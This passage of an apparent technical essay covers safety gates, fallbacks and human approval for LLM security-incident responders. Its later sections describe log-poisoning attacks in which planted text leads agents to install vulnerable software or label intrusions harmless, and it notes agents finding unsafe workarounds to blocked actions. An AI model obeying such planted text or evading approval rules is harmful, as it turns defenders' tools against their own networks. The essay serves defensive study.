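*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording which object each action used. Its rules can require an agent to use the same item it checked earlier. In one example, a driving system had to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it to detect moving objects. Each call the agent made was allowed individually, but it used the estimate without validating it and then validated only the final result.

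VIGIL caught 95.8 per cent of violations in 152 recorded runs, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. It beat the strongest competing method by 15.8 points on F1, which combines the two measures. Li and colleagues say that AgentSpec and Progent lack the memory for such rules. This seems too harsh on AgentSpec, whose conditions can in principle examine the agent's earlier steps, though someone would have to write the code to track each object. VIGIL monitors only tool calls, so it misses anything that happens inside a script.

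The effect of blocking an action on the rest of the task is less clear. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking can help, because a forbidden change may permanently ruin a customer's booking. According to Yu, Kim and Choi, the four checks in that study raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite result in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies. In one study, checks blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents often found another unsafe route, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result comes from a single study, and they give most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty.

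An LLM responder could find such routes too. SOCpilot's rules require approval for isolating a host but not for blocking an outgoing address. Without approval to isolate a server, a responder could block the addresses the server depends on, one by one, until it was effectively isolated. The team would need a rule about the combined effect of blocks, or at least a cap on the number per server.

### Should this host be isolated now?

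Suppose the responder proposes "isolate host: FIN-22". The action is on the list, FIN-22 exists, the forensic collection has finished, and the duty manager has approved the isolation. A gate can reliably confirm all of this if its records are accurate, but these checks don't establish that an intruder is on FIN-22 or that isolating it would do less harm than leaving it connected.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can settle such questions, because the necessary facts become available at different times. The company's policy exists before the incident, the state of the network has to be observed during it, and some effects appear only after the action starts. The paper places AgentSpec among the checks on policy and intent.

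In practice the division is less strict, because a rule's condition can be any code, including code that looks up live information. If FIN-22 runs the payroll on the last day of the month, a rule can require a second approval on that day. Teams should turn as many of these facts as they can into conditions, since a lookup takes little compute and gives the same answer however persuasive the LLM's reasoning sounds.

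Whether FIN-22 is compromised is harder to check. The taxiing aircraft's monitor could check the plane's position by satellite navigation, but a network has no instrument that measures whether an intruder controls a machine. The team has only alerts and logs, and it brought in the LLM to interpret them. If a simple rule could interpret them reliably, the team could put it in a playbook and would hardly need the LLM.

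A team can use a stricter rule instead, such as requiring alerts from two independent sensors before any isolation. This would prevent some mistaken isolations but delay the response to a careful intruder who had triggered only one sensor. While the gate holds the action back, FIN-22 stays connected, and any intruder can keep using it.

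## What to fall back to when acting and waiting can both do harm

A flight controller's fallback has to recover the aircraft from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, without a dangerous jolt when it takes over. A security team also needs a fallback when a gate rejects an LLM responder's action, because an intruder may still be active. A safe fallback is harder to find in security, since isolating a server may stop a business from operating and leaving it connected may let the intruder spread.

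### What a flight fallback has to do

Hobbs and colleagues divide fallbacks by what happens after they take over. A recovery controller handles an emergency and gives control back as soon as it can, as Auto GCAS does. A reversionary controller finishes the job, perhaps less well than the primary controller would have. Recovery ends in a safe condition, such as circling over clear ground, but a tiny disturbance can push the vehicle out of that condition, so the fallback should keep bringing it back. On a company network, the disturbance comes from the intruder. Disabling one stolen account gives no lasting safety if the intruder has the passwords to two more.

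The danger in handing an incident over to a fallback comes from half-finished work. Two incident responses can't be blended the way a fader blends two steering commands to avoid a jolt. Suppose the responder has disabled a stolen account and is about to end the account's open sessions when the monitor stops it. If the fallback playbook starts by checking whether the account is active, it will find the account disabled and close the incident while the intruder carries on in an open session. A fallback therefore needs a record of the steps that have already run, and it should check the state of the network itself.

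Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do or the system isn't critical, and that applies to many uses in security. A well-rehearsed playbook can handle an ordinary phished password, so an LLM with a monitor and a fallback would only add parts that can break. An LLM that only drafts incident reports isn't critical, so it needs an editor rather than run-time assurance.

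That leaves serious incidents that the playbooks don't cover. The Boeing 777's normal controller should stay within the conditions its older secondary controller can handle, but a security team wants an LLM for the incidents its older method can't handle.

### Why doing nothing is not a safe default

If the team isolates FIN-22, the payroll server, on the last day of the month, nobody gets paid, but an intruder left on it can copy the payroll and move on to other servers.

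Waiting can do harm, though it can look cautious because nothing visibly breaks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this harm by simulating the logs of a large company, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems, and letting an LLM decide which alerts analysts should see. The two Gemini models tested closed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but they also closed so many genuine alerts that 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no open alert left. No analyst would have looked at those attacks, so waiting would have meant never responding to them.

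Hobbs and colleagues show that which mistake does less harm depends on the system. Lift doors must almost never miss a person standing in the way, but they may reopen for no reason, since passengers can usually take the stairs. Auto GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground, must almost never do so needlessly. A security team faces both kinds of case on the same network, so it can't choose one default for everything. Locking one employee's account by mistake is like a lift door reopening, while isolating the payroll server by mistake is closer to a needless pull-up.

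### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

Teams can first sort their actions by how many people a mistake would affect and how long it would take to undo. The times below are rough guesses for an ordinary company, and each team would have to replace them with its own.

| Action | Who suffers if it is a mistake | Time to undo | What undoing does not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Nobody | None | Nothing is lost |
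| End a user's open sessions | One person | Minutes | Unsaved work |
| Disable an employee's account | One person | Minutes to a day | Lost working time |
| Isolate a laptop | One person | Minutes to an hour | Lost working time |
| Block an outside address | Everyone who uses it | Minutes | Messages and orders missed meanwhile |
| Kill a process | Users of that program | Minutes | The contents of memory, including evidence |
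| Isolate a shared server | A department or the whole company | Minutes to reconnect, hours to restart what depends on it | Lost sales, missed payments |
| Reset administrator credentials | Administrators, and any software that uses them | Hours to days | The old password, which nobody should reuse |
| Wipe and restore a machine | Everyone who uses it | Hours | Evidence, and any work since the last backup |

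Isolating a laptop and isolating a shared server may use the same command, so the team has to classify each action together with its target.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes three tiers of this kind. Read-only queries run automatically. Reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, runs once a second LLM has checked the reasoning. Irreversible and high-stakes steps wait for a person. The agent must also supply a script to undo each action it proposes, and the system first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network. The trial run is meant to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only DNS server, the machine that turns names into network addresses.

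Vallabhaneni and colleagues put disconnecting a host in the top tier and call it irreversible. That is wrong, because an administrator can reconnect the host, but the caution makes sense for a server that many people use. They also contradict themselves, saying in one place that reversible containment runs automatically and in another that every configuration change needs a person's approval. Their experiments don't test any of this, because the trained part of the system chose only among four kinds of query and a final verdict. It never contained anything, so the undo scripts were never used.

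If the responder cuts a server's only network connection, an undo script that has to reach the server over that connection will fail. A team should run each undo script on a test machine before allowing the responder to take the action the script is meant to reverse.

Even a script that works restores only the setting. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses LLMs to plan how to reconnect customers after a power cut. The software tries each plan on a copy of the simulated grid, carries out only the first step of the best one, and then plans again. If a step would overload a line or push a voltage out of range, the software puts the grid back as it was, which in a simulation undoes everything. A company can reconnect its order server, but customers who went elsewhere may not come back, and the company can't take back any data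 the intruder copied. Reconnecting a compromised laptop also restores the intruder's access. Carrying out one step at a time is still a good habit for security teams, because it limits how far a bad plan gets before someone notices.

### Is a mistaken lockout a big deal?

Security practitioners disagree about automatic action. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 members of security operations centres at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own organisation to find weaknesses) and six managers or security chiefs. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, they listed uses for LLMs, drew a workflow, argued against their own design and rated five risks. Two researchers coded each transcript independently, then settled their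 differences.

One analyst argued that acting late is a bigger risk than misclassifying an alert: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal." An administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst thought automated actions were too risky and doubted they were feasible. The first analyst works in-house, while the second works for a provider that protects outside customers. That may explain part of the disagreement, since a provider's mistake locks out a customer's staff, but two people are too few to tell.

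The study is good evidence of what experienced people worry about, but it can't settle who is right. All the participants had used LLMs, most were from Western Europe, and many came through the researchers' contacts or recommendations from other participants. Nobody checked their opinions against incident records.

A simple cost comparison helps more. Let p be the probability that an intruder is using the account, D the cost of the disruption if there is no intruder, and L the extra damage an intruder would do before a person decides. Assume that acting now prevents all of that damage. If there is an intruder, someone will have to lock the account eventually, so locking it now adds no disruption. Then

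expected cost of acting now = (1 − p) × D

expected cost of waiting = p × L

and acting now is cheaper when p is greater than D / (D + L).

Suppose an employee's account may have been stolen, as in one of the attacks that Koutidis and colleagues simulated. A mistaken lockout would cost £200 in lost work, while an intruder could do £20,000 of damage in the half hour before an analyst decides. In a second case, the intruder may be on a retailer's order server that brings in £60,000 an hour and would take four hours to check and reconnect. The probability of an intruder is 30 per cent in both cases.

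| | Lock the account | Isolate the order server |
|---|---|---|
| D, disruption if there is no intruder | £200 | £240,000 |
| L, extra damage if there is one and the team waits | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Expected cost of acting now | £140 | £168,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | £6,000 | £30,000 |
| Act now if p is above | 1% | 71% |

With the same evidence, the team should lock the account at once and leave the server connected until someone has looked at it.

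The better choice for the server changes again if the evidence points to ransomware that could do £2 million of damage in that half hour. Waiting then costs £600,000 on average, so isolating the server is cheaper. L is also the number the team knows least about. It grows when the analyst is asleep, so the right action may be different at night than in the afternoon.

The value of D can be just as misleading. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that an LLM kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. If the backup program has its own account, an automatic lockout would stop the backups, and the company might not find out until it needed them. It is reasonable to assume that locking an employee's login will do little harm, but not to assume the same of an account that software uses.

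An LLM can make part of this comparison. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) predicts how recovery would go after each candidate action and discards actions it expects to lead to a longer recovery. It also compares the alerts it predicted with those that arrive, as a partial check on its forecasts. But recovery time doesn't measure what the business loses in the meantime. A quick recovery that takes the order server offline at noon may cost more than a slower one that keeps it running.

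### Four possible fallbacks

If the incident matches an existing playbook, the software can run it instead of the LLM's plan. A playbook is the closest equivalent to the 777's secondary controller, because people have used it and know what it does. It fails when the incident doesn't match, and a partial match may be worse than none. For example, a playbook for a phished password will reset the password and report success even if the intruder has already created a second account.

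Playbooks also go out of date, and once the LLM handles most incidents, people are less likely to notice that a step calls a firewall the company has replaced. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many playbooks were not clear or detailed enough, especially for less experienced analysts, who are quite likely to be on duty at night. A team that names a playbook as its fallback should run it on a test network regularly and after every change to the tools the playbook uses.

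Reverting to older software doesn't necessarily provide a response to an attack either. SENTINEL-RL has a switch that returns the whole system to rule-based logging in under a minute. The switch stops a misbehaving agent, but logging doesn't contain an intruder.

The team can take a **reversible holding action** from the upper part of the table that slows the intruder with little disruption, such as ending the user's sessions. For the order server, the team could block connections to outside addresses the server has never used. Suppose this costs £5,000 if there is no intruder and prevents 80 per cent of the £100,000 damage if there is one. If the probability of an intruder is 30 per cent, the expected cost is £3,500 for disruption plus £6,000 for the remaining damage. The total, £9,500, is well below the cost of either waiting or isolating the server.

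The 80 per cent is a guess, and the hold would not slow an intruder who works through an address the server already uses. The intruder may also notice the block and speed up. The team also has to decide when the hold ends for each kind of machine. A hold that expires after an hour gives the server back to the intruder if no analyst has looked, while one that lasts until someone lifts it becomes a permanent fault if it is forgotten. The team could keep a laptop isolated until someone checks it. For a server, it could call a second person after twenty minutes and let the hold expire after an hour.

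One fallback is to reduce the LLM's authority, so that it can keep investigating with read-only tools but can't change anything. This suits cases where the evidence is weak, because another ten minutes of searching may settle whether there is an intruder. Canale compared an LLM that received a fixed package of evidence with one that could look up more. With the smaller Gemini model, the share of attacks that still reached analysts rose from 30 to 47 per cent, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. With Gemini 4, the share rose only from 37 to 41 per cent. Reducing the LLM's authority also means that it can't stop an intruder while it investigates.

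**Handover to an analyst.** A person can notice that an incident fits no known pattern, call the finance department and invent a response. But analysts are few and not always available. Canale's recommended system sends the highest-risk alerts, which covered 80 per cent of the detected attacks, to analysts without asking the LLM. The LLM decided whether to close the other 25 attacks and wrongly closed none, although it wrongly closed four in a further set of simulations. Analysts could cope because they saw only about six false alarms a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the detection methods found half as large a share of attacks under the same limit on false alarms.

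The handover also has to be usable by an analyst who has just been woken at 3 a.m. The analyst needs to know which steps have run, which are half done, what the hold is blocking and when it expires. A long explanation of the LLM's reasoning is less urgent.

For a serious incident that no playbook covers, it is sensible to apply a holding action first, then let the LLM investigate with read-only access, and then call an analyst. None of these steps is safe alone, because the holding action expires or contains the incident only partly, the investigation doesn't contain it at all, and the analyst arrives late.

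### Being faster than the intruder

A fallback that works but comes too late is no use. The team needs

detection time + decision time + execution time < time the intruder needs

where the last term is, for example, the time it takes to get from the first machine to a second one.

Published response times often leave out the slowest part, which is human approval. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that ends with human approval, but their breakdown stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. It includes no time for the analyst to review and approve it.

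That figure also understates how long detection can take. The alarm goes off when one machine makes more than 25 logins within ten seconds. The test supplied ten events a second, so enough of them arrived in about two and a half seconds, and the measured detection delay was 2.3 seconds. An intruder who logs in to one new machine a minute would never set off this alarm, so the detection time would have no upper limit.

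A more sensitive detector fills the analysts' queue with false alarms. Canale ran several methods on recordings of three staged attacks on a real computer. One caught all three, 140 seconds after the first malicious event, but raised 109 false alarms a day. Stricter versions that raised 12 to 20 a day caught none of the attacks.

Canale also simulated the decision itself, using 73 attacks over two days. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the software isolated a machine or account when the LLM was at least 80 per cent confident of an attack, closed the alert when the LLM called it benign, and sent the rest to a person.

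| | Person reviews everything | LLM acts when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

The automatic policy was three times as fast and contained about half as many attacks. The two median times cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show how much faster the software would have been on the same attacks. Raising the confidence requirement to 95 per cent reduced wrongful actions only from 2 of 16 actions a day to 1.3 of 14. One of the two wrongful actions a day might be isolating an engineer who is trying to fix an outage, an example Canale gives.

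Much of the loss probably comes from letting the LLM close alerts. A team could let it act when it is confident but never let it dismiss an alert. This should keep most of the speed, but it would require many more than six reviews a day.

The 28.7-minute figure rests on an assumed distribution of review delays during working hours, and neither study timed how long real intruders take to move between machines. A team can measure both from its own closed incidents. It should look at the fastest intruders, because half of all intruders move faster than the median. If the fastest tenth reached a second machine within 6 minutes and approval usually takes 25, approval can't be the only protection against them, however good the analysts are. If ending sessions takes ten seconds and the intruder then needs 40 minutes to find another way in, an automatic hold gives the analyst enough time to decide.

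Execution takes time too. An order to isolate a laptop has no effect while the laptop is switched off, but the software may still record the order as sent. The clock should stop when a check confirms that the laptop is isolated.

### Can a person catch a plausible mistake?

Human approval is the most popular safeguard in this field, and most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted someone to verify an LLM's output before it took effect. This safeguard works only if the person would reject a bad plan. LLM plans are likely to cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, because even the bad ones read well.

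Participants rated over-reliance the most serious of the five risks. One manager said that if the LLM works well, an analyst would skip a review because that is easier, then skip another, until the LLM is making the decisions and nobody has noticed. A few participants admitted that they don't always check. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and growing familiarity, and said that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

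An LLM's explanations may not help people catch its mistakes. Many participants wanted the LLM to give reasons and sources so that they could check its work, but one engineer pointed out that it can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. Some said that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's errors, which is a problem if LLMs are most useful to junior staff, as others thought.

These are reports and predictions, not measurements of how often analysts approve bad plans. The interviewers themselves had also put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it seem more important. Thurner and colleagues suggest the experiment needed, in which senior and junior analysts would handle alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while researchers vary the LLM's explanations.

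The number of approvals matters even without that experiment. An analyst who reviews 76 alerts in an eight-hour day has just over six minutes for each, with no breaks. Suppose one plan in twenty is wrong, and the analyst approves 40 per cent of all plans without looking and rejects 90 per cent of the wrong plans among the rest. The analyst then catches only 54 per cent of the wrong plans, and approves nearly two of the roughly four that arrive each day.

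Most participants wanted LLMs to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This is reasonable for alerts, since a missed attack usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. But every extra false alarm takes time from other reviews, so past some point this approach leads to more missed attacks. Leaning towards false alarms is also dangerous when the responder acts automatically, because its false alarms cause outages.

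A team can make approval a stronger check by asking for it less often. If ending a session by mistake does almost no harm, the agent can end sessions without approval, and the analyst can spend half an hour on the order server. Progent, the rule system described earlier, likewise requires approval only if a change would allow the agent to do something new. The approval screen can also require more than a "yes", such as the log entry that shows the intruder is on this machine, so that an analyst who can't name one has a reason to stop.

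The team can also measure how often analysts catch bad plans by adding known bad ones to the queue, with the software set to refuse them even if an analyst approves them. If analysts reject 22 out of 40 over three months, the team knows that its approval gate catches roughly half of such mistakes, and it can stop treating approval as proof that an analyst reviewed the plan.

Analysts also need practice because their skills may fade as they get used to LLMs. One interviewee expected this to happen, and asked how many people can still read a paper map. If analysts only ever approve the LLM's plans, they will be least prepared when it fails and they have to write one themselves. As with a neglected playbook, the remedy is for the team to switch the LLM off every so often and let analysts handle an exercise, or a few low-risk incidents, from start to finish.

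## When the attacker supplies the monitor's evidence

Gates, fallbacks and analysts all rely on evidence of what is happening. On an aircraft this evidence comes from sensors, which can break, while a security team gets it mostly from logs and alerts, which an intruder can partly write.

### How aircraft handle a bad reading

An airliner measures its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, with small vanes near the nose. Too large an angle stalls the wing. When a control system depends heavily on such a measurement, engineers often fit three sensors and use the middle reading. If the sensors show 4, 5 and 25 degrees, the computer uses 5, while an average would give more than 11. The middle reading stays within the range of the two good sensors no matter how wrong the third is.

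With only two sensors, the computer can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which one is wrong. It can still switch off the function that needs the measurement and warn the pilots.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with other data available to the computer. Software can reject a value that is physically impossible or that has changed faster than the aircraft can move. It can also estimate the value from other instruments and compare the two. In steady flight through still air, the angle of attack is about the angle of the nose minus the angle of climb. If the nose is 15 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 10 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 5 degrees, so an angle-of-attack vane that shows 25 is probably broken.

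All this works well because faults aren't deliberate. Broken sensors seldom give the same wrong reading, although two vanes that freeze at the same angle will outvote a good one. An attacker who could set two of the three readings would win every vote, and would choose a plausible number.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down by moving the horizontal stabiliser when the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack vane on each side, but MCAS acted on a high reading from one without even comparing the two. The FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also describes MCAS as vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

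The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* gives the accident investigators' account of the Lion Air flight 610 crash in October 2018. At takeoff, the aircraft's left vane was reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots brought it back up with their trim switches. MCAS was built to act again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming if the reading was still high, and it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. Eventually the crew no longer fully countered it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had dealt with the same fault by switching off the electric trim and finishing the flight by hand.

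In March 2019, the left vane's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees more than the right's. That crew apparently switched off the electric trim too, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crash killed 157 people.

Boeing had rated unintended MCAS operation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the failed vane that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't experience the other effects of a failed vane, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews faced all of these at once and didn't respond as Boeing and the FAA had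 assumed.

There is stronger evidence that Boeing tested the MCAS hazard without simulating what would cause it than for another common criticism, that MCAS had more authority than its safety assessment assumed. The FAA does list trim authority as a safety issue. But according to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after it revised MCAS in 2016, and kept the same rating.

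A security team can make the same mistake by testing a responder with an exercise that isolates a server. The team learns how staff cope with an isolation, but not how they cope when forged alerts caused it and are still arriving.

### What an intruder can write

An intruder chooses some of what a security log records, whereas nobody wanted the vanes to fail. A failed login leaves the attempted username in the log, and a web request leaves the requested URL. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an outsider needs no password to put text in the log, because the log records text sent in the attack itself.

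*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower route, in which an attacker plants text in the description of an address in a threat-intelligence feed, a shared list of suspicious addresses. The text does nothing until an unrelated alert makes the security software look up that address and pass the description to the LLM.

An intruder could use this access to make the responder take a harmful action, miss an intrusion, or trigger so many pointless interventions that staff switch it off. Missed intrusions and pointless interventions can happen without breaking any action rule.

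### Turning the responder against its own network

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues ran the best-known test of harmful actions, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026). They attacked LLM agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. In their attack, an outsider sends requests that are bound to fail, and the application logs some of their text, which suggests a believable cause for the errors and a harmful repair. The burst of errors also triggers an alert, so the agent investigates and reads the text.

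The researchers used three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The three harmful repairs were installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agents produced the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the 180 trials.

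The attack's success rate fell to 82 per cent on the hotel service, where an outsider could plant text only in web addresses, which garbled it. The rate was 96 per cent with GPT-4o and 84 per cent with GPT-4.1. Another LLM judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, which tell the model outright to drop its task, and none worked. In about half of those runs, the agent recognised that someone was attacking the application. The successful text gave the agent an easy way to finish its task without changing the task. Two commercial-grade injection detectors missed every example, and a third caught 15 per cent.

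The agents also often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the web server, which an outsider might not have known. An analyst asked to approve the repair would see a report whose easily checked details were all accurate.

These were IT-operations agents running models that are now old, and they could propose almost any repair. Pasquini and colleagues expect the method to work on security responders but didn't test any. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models, some of them newer, with commands planted in cloud logs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in 160 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B ran them 86 per cent of the time. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but Sonnet still ran other commands that Shah classed as dangerous in 19 per cent of trials, even though it often spotted the attack.

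When Shah told the models to investigate without fixing anything, most never or almost never ran a planted command, but Llama still did in 30 per cent of trials. Removing the tools that make changes is therefore safer than asking a model not to use them.

A closed action vocabulary would have blocked the harmful repairs in the AI Oops study, because no sensible list of actions would include installing an older web server. But an intruder might still manipulate a system like Koutidis and colleagues' into blocking the address of the company's payment provider.

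### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own internal AI tools. Binance said the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that the attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months, and that the withdrawals went on for nearly four hours.

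News reports differ on what the attackers reached with the AI tool. Radar Digital reports that they used it to reach wallet systems, while EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) mentions wallet engineers' devices. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026).

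The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the theft to employees who let AI write their software. That is an interpretation, and a fake interview or a tampered download could just as easily fool a programmer who writes every line by hand. The thieves' thousands of rapid transfers looked automated, but Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions.

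The theft shows that intruders will use a company's AI tool to get further into its systems. A responder that can disable accounts and isolate servers would be at least as useful to them. However, the internal tool may not have been a security responder, and the theft doesn't show that planted log text works outside a laboratory.

### Making it miss the intrusion

Pandey and Bhujang tested whether planted text could hide an attack. They generated artificial logs, added misleading text to the malicious entries, and asked GPT-4o-mini to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. Without a defence, false claims that an administrator had already cleared the entry led the model to label 68 per cent of malicious entries harmless. In summaries, text that imitated the end of the log worked 96 per cent of the time.

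Of the defences tested, the best on average told the model to treat log fields as untrusted data and restricted its answer to a few fixed options. It cut the average attack success rate from 26.6 to 11.8 per cent. But that average includes two kinds of planted text that hardly ever worked, and an intruder would use the most effective of the four kinds tested.

| Task | Best attack, no defence | Best attack, fixed options | Average of four attacks, fixed options |
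|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 33% | 12% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 38% | 16% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 20% | 8% |

The fixed options don't solve the problem because "harmless" has to be one of them. Gazani and colleagues' system has the same gap because it checks that the LLM's chosen action is on an approved list, and that list includes "none".

The experiment used one small, older model and artificial logs, so its percentages won't apply to current systems. It also gave the attacker only one try, while a real intruder can send a thousand requests.

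A team may not notice that an attacker is causing an LLM to miss things, because LLMs also miss a lot when no one interferes. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven LLMs reconstructed attacks to investigate. On average, the LLMs gathered enough evidence for only 44 per cent of the attack steps that the logs could have revealed.

### Getting staff to switch it off

An intruder can also make the responder act too often. Staff could then lose trust in it, much as one pilot expected pilots to switch off Auto GCAS after a single false pull-up. Suppose an intruder triggers ten needless isolations a day, and each takes an analyst 20 minutes to check and reverse. That takes up over three hours of analyst time a day, and the people using those machines lose work too. After a week, a manager may reasonably turn off automatic isolation, and the intruder can then attack without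 triggering it.

Pasquini and colleagues show that triggering a response is easy. Their alert went off after 100 failed web requests in a minute, which anyone can send. They didn't study how staff react to repeated false alarms, so there is much less evidence for the danger of false alarms than for that of harmful actions.

### Removing the planted text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During set-up, the team sends a harmless marker through every input it can find and searches the logs to see where the marker appears. In operation, software replaces any text in those places with a label such as "User#12". It always uses the same label for the same text, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in 300 times.

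None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with the shield in place. When there was no attack, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 fault-finding runs with the shield and 18 without it. The shield's effect on ordinary fault-finding seems negligible, but the agent never solved five of the twelve faults with or without it, so the test could show a loss only on the other seven. The shield can miss an input that nobody found during set-up, and it doesn't stop intruders who can reach the agent by another route.

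Replacing outsiders' text with placeholders would probably hinder a security responder more, because that text may be the main evidence of an attack, whereas it rarely helps to explain a misconfigured server. Analysts can recognise an attempt to break into a database from the wording of the web request, but not from a placeholder such as "Request#16". A team could let ordinary detection rules read the original text and give the LLM only their verdicts. This keeps the protection but leaves the LLM with less to interpret.

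### Separating data from instructions

The strongest later defences let the system read untrusted text but limit what the text can influence. They use information-flow control, which labels each piece of data by its source and carries the label to everything derived from it. In CaMeL, an influential 2025 design, one model plans from the user's request and never sees untrusted text, while another reads that text but can't use tools.

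RANDORI, the system presented in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), has the best reported combination of safety and usefulness. The paper also reran CaMeL with its policies switched on, and CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. RANDORI was almost as secure and about as useful as an undefended agent. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also improves on CaMeL, completing roughly twice as many workplace-messaging tasks under similar policies. Whenever a model reads untrusted data, it lowers the model's permissions to those of the data's source.

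But how much this protection limits the agent depends on the task. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents that tracks data this way, blocked all 40 attack runs without asking anyone for approval. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. The second result is more relevant to incident responders, who nearly always work with untrusted data.

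Letting a person approve exceptions should recover some of the lost tasks. In 39 of the 45 attack runs where the planted text reached the model, Flowsh's first request for approval was for the attack. An analyst who hasn't already approved many harmless requests has a better chance of noticing a malicious one.

None of these experiments involved incident response, which is a particularly hard case. If the LLM must settle its plan before it reads the logs, the plan will be something like "if the alert reports malware, isolate the machine it names", which is close to a playbook. Separating the plan from the data also doesn't make the data true, so if the planner decides to block one address, the intruder may still have chosen which one. *The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a weakness that several of these systems share in handling tasks where the user tells the agent to do what a document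 says, and "follow the steps in this ticket" is a normal request in a security team.

### Two readers of the same log

A team might add a second LLM to check the responder's conclusions against the logs. This would catch some mistakes, but both models read the logs, so text an attacker has planted there can mislead both. *SPIDES* (2026), a defence for agents that browse the web, treats the output of any model that has read attacker-controlled text as attacker-controlled too. Under that rule, the second LLM's approval provides no assurance whenever the logs contain planted text, which is when the team most needs the check.

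Showing the second LLM only the responder's summary doesn't solve this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studied groups of agents that each had their own protection. In every successful attack, untrusted text had passed from one agent into the next agent's trusted instructions. Separate channels for data and instructions stopped the attacks, though some ordinary tasks still failed.

An attacker can't persuade a monitor made of fixed rules, but can feed it false evidence. Suppose the monitor allows an isolation only after alerts from two detection products. If both products read FIN-22's own log, one forged entry can trigger both alerts. Tampering can also hide an attack. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that altered evidence may lead a diagnostic system to a relatively harmless explanation.

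The monitor on the taxiing aircraft was more independent because it used satellite navigation, which doesn't depend on the camera. A security team can look for the same independence by asking what an intruder would need in order to falsify each kind of evidence.

| Evidence about FIN-22 | What an intruder needs to falsify it |
|---|---|
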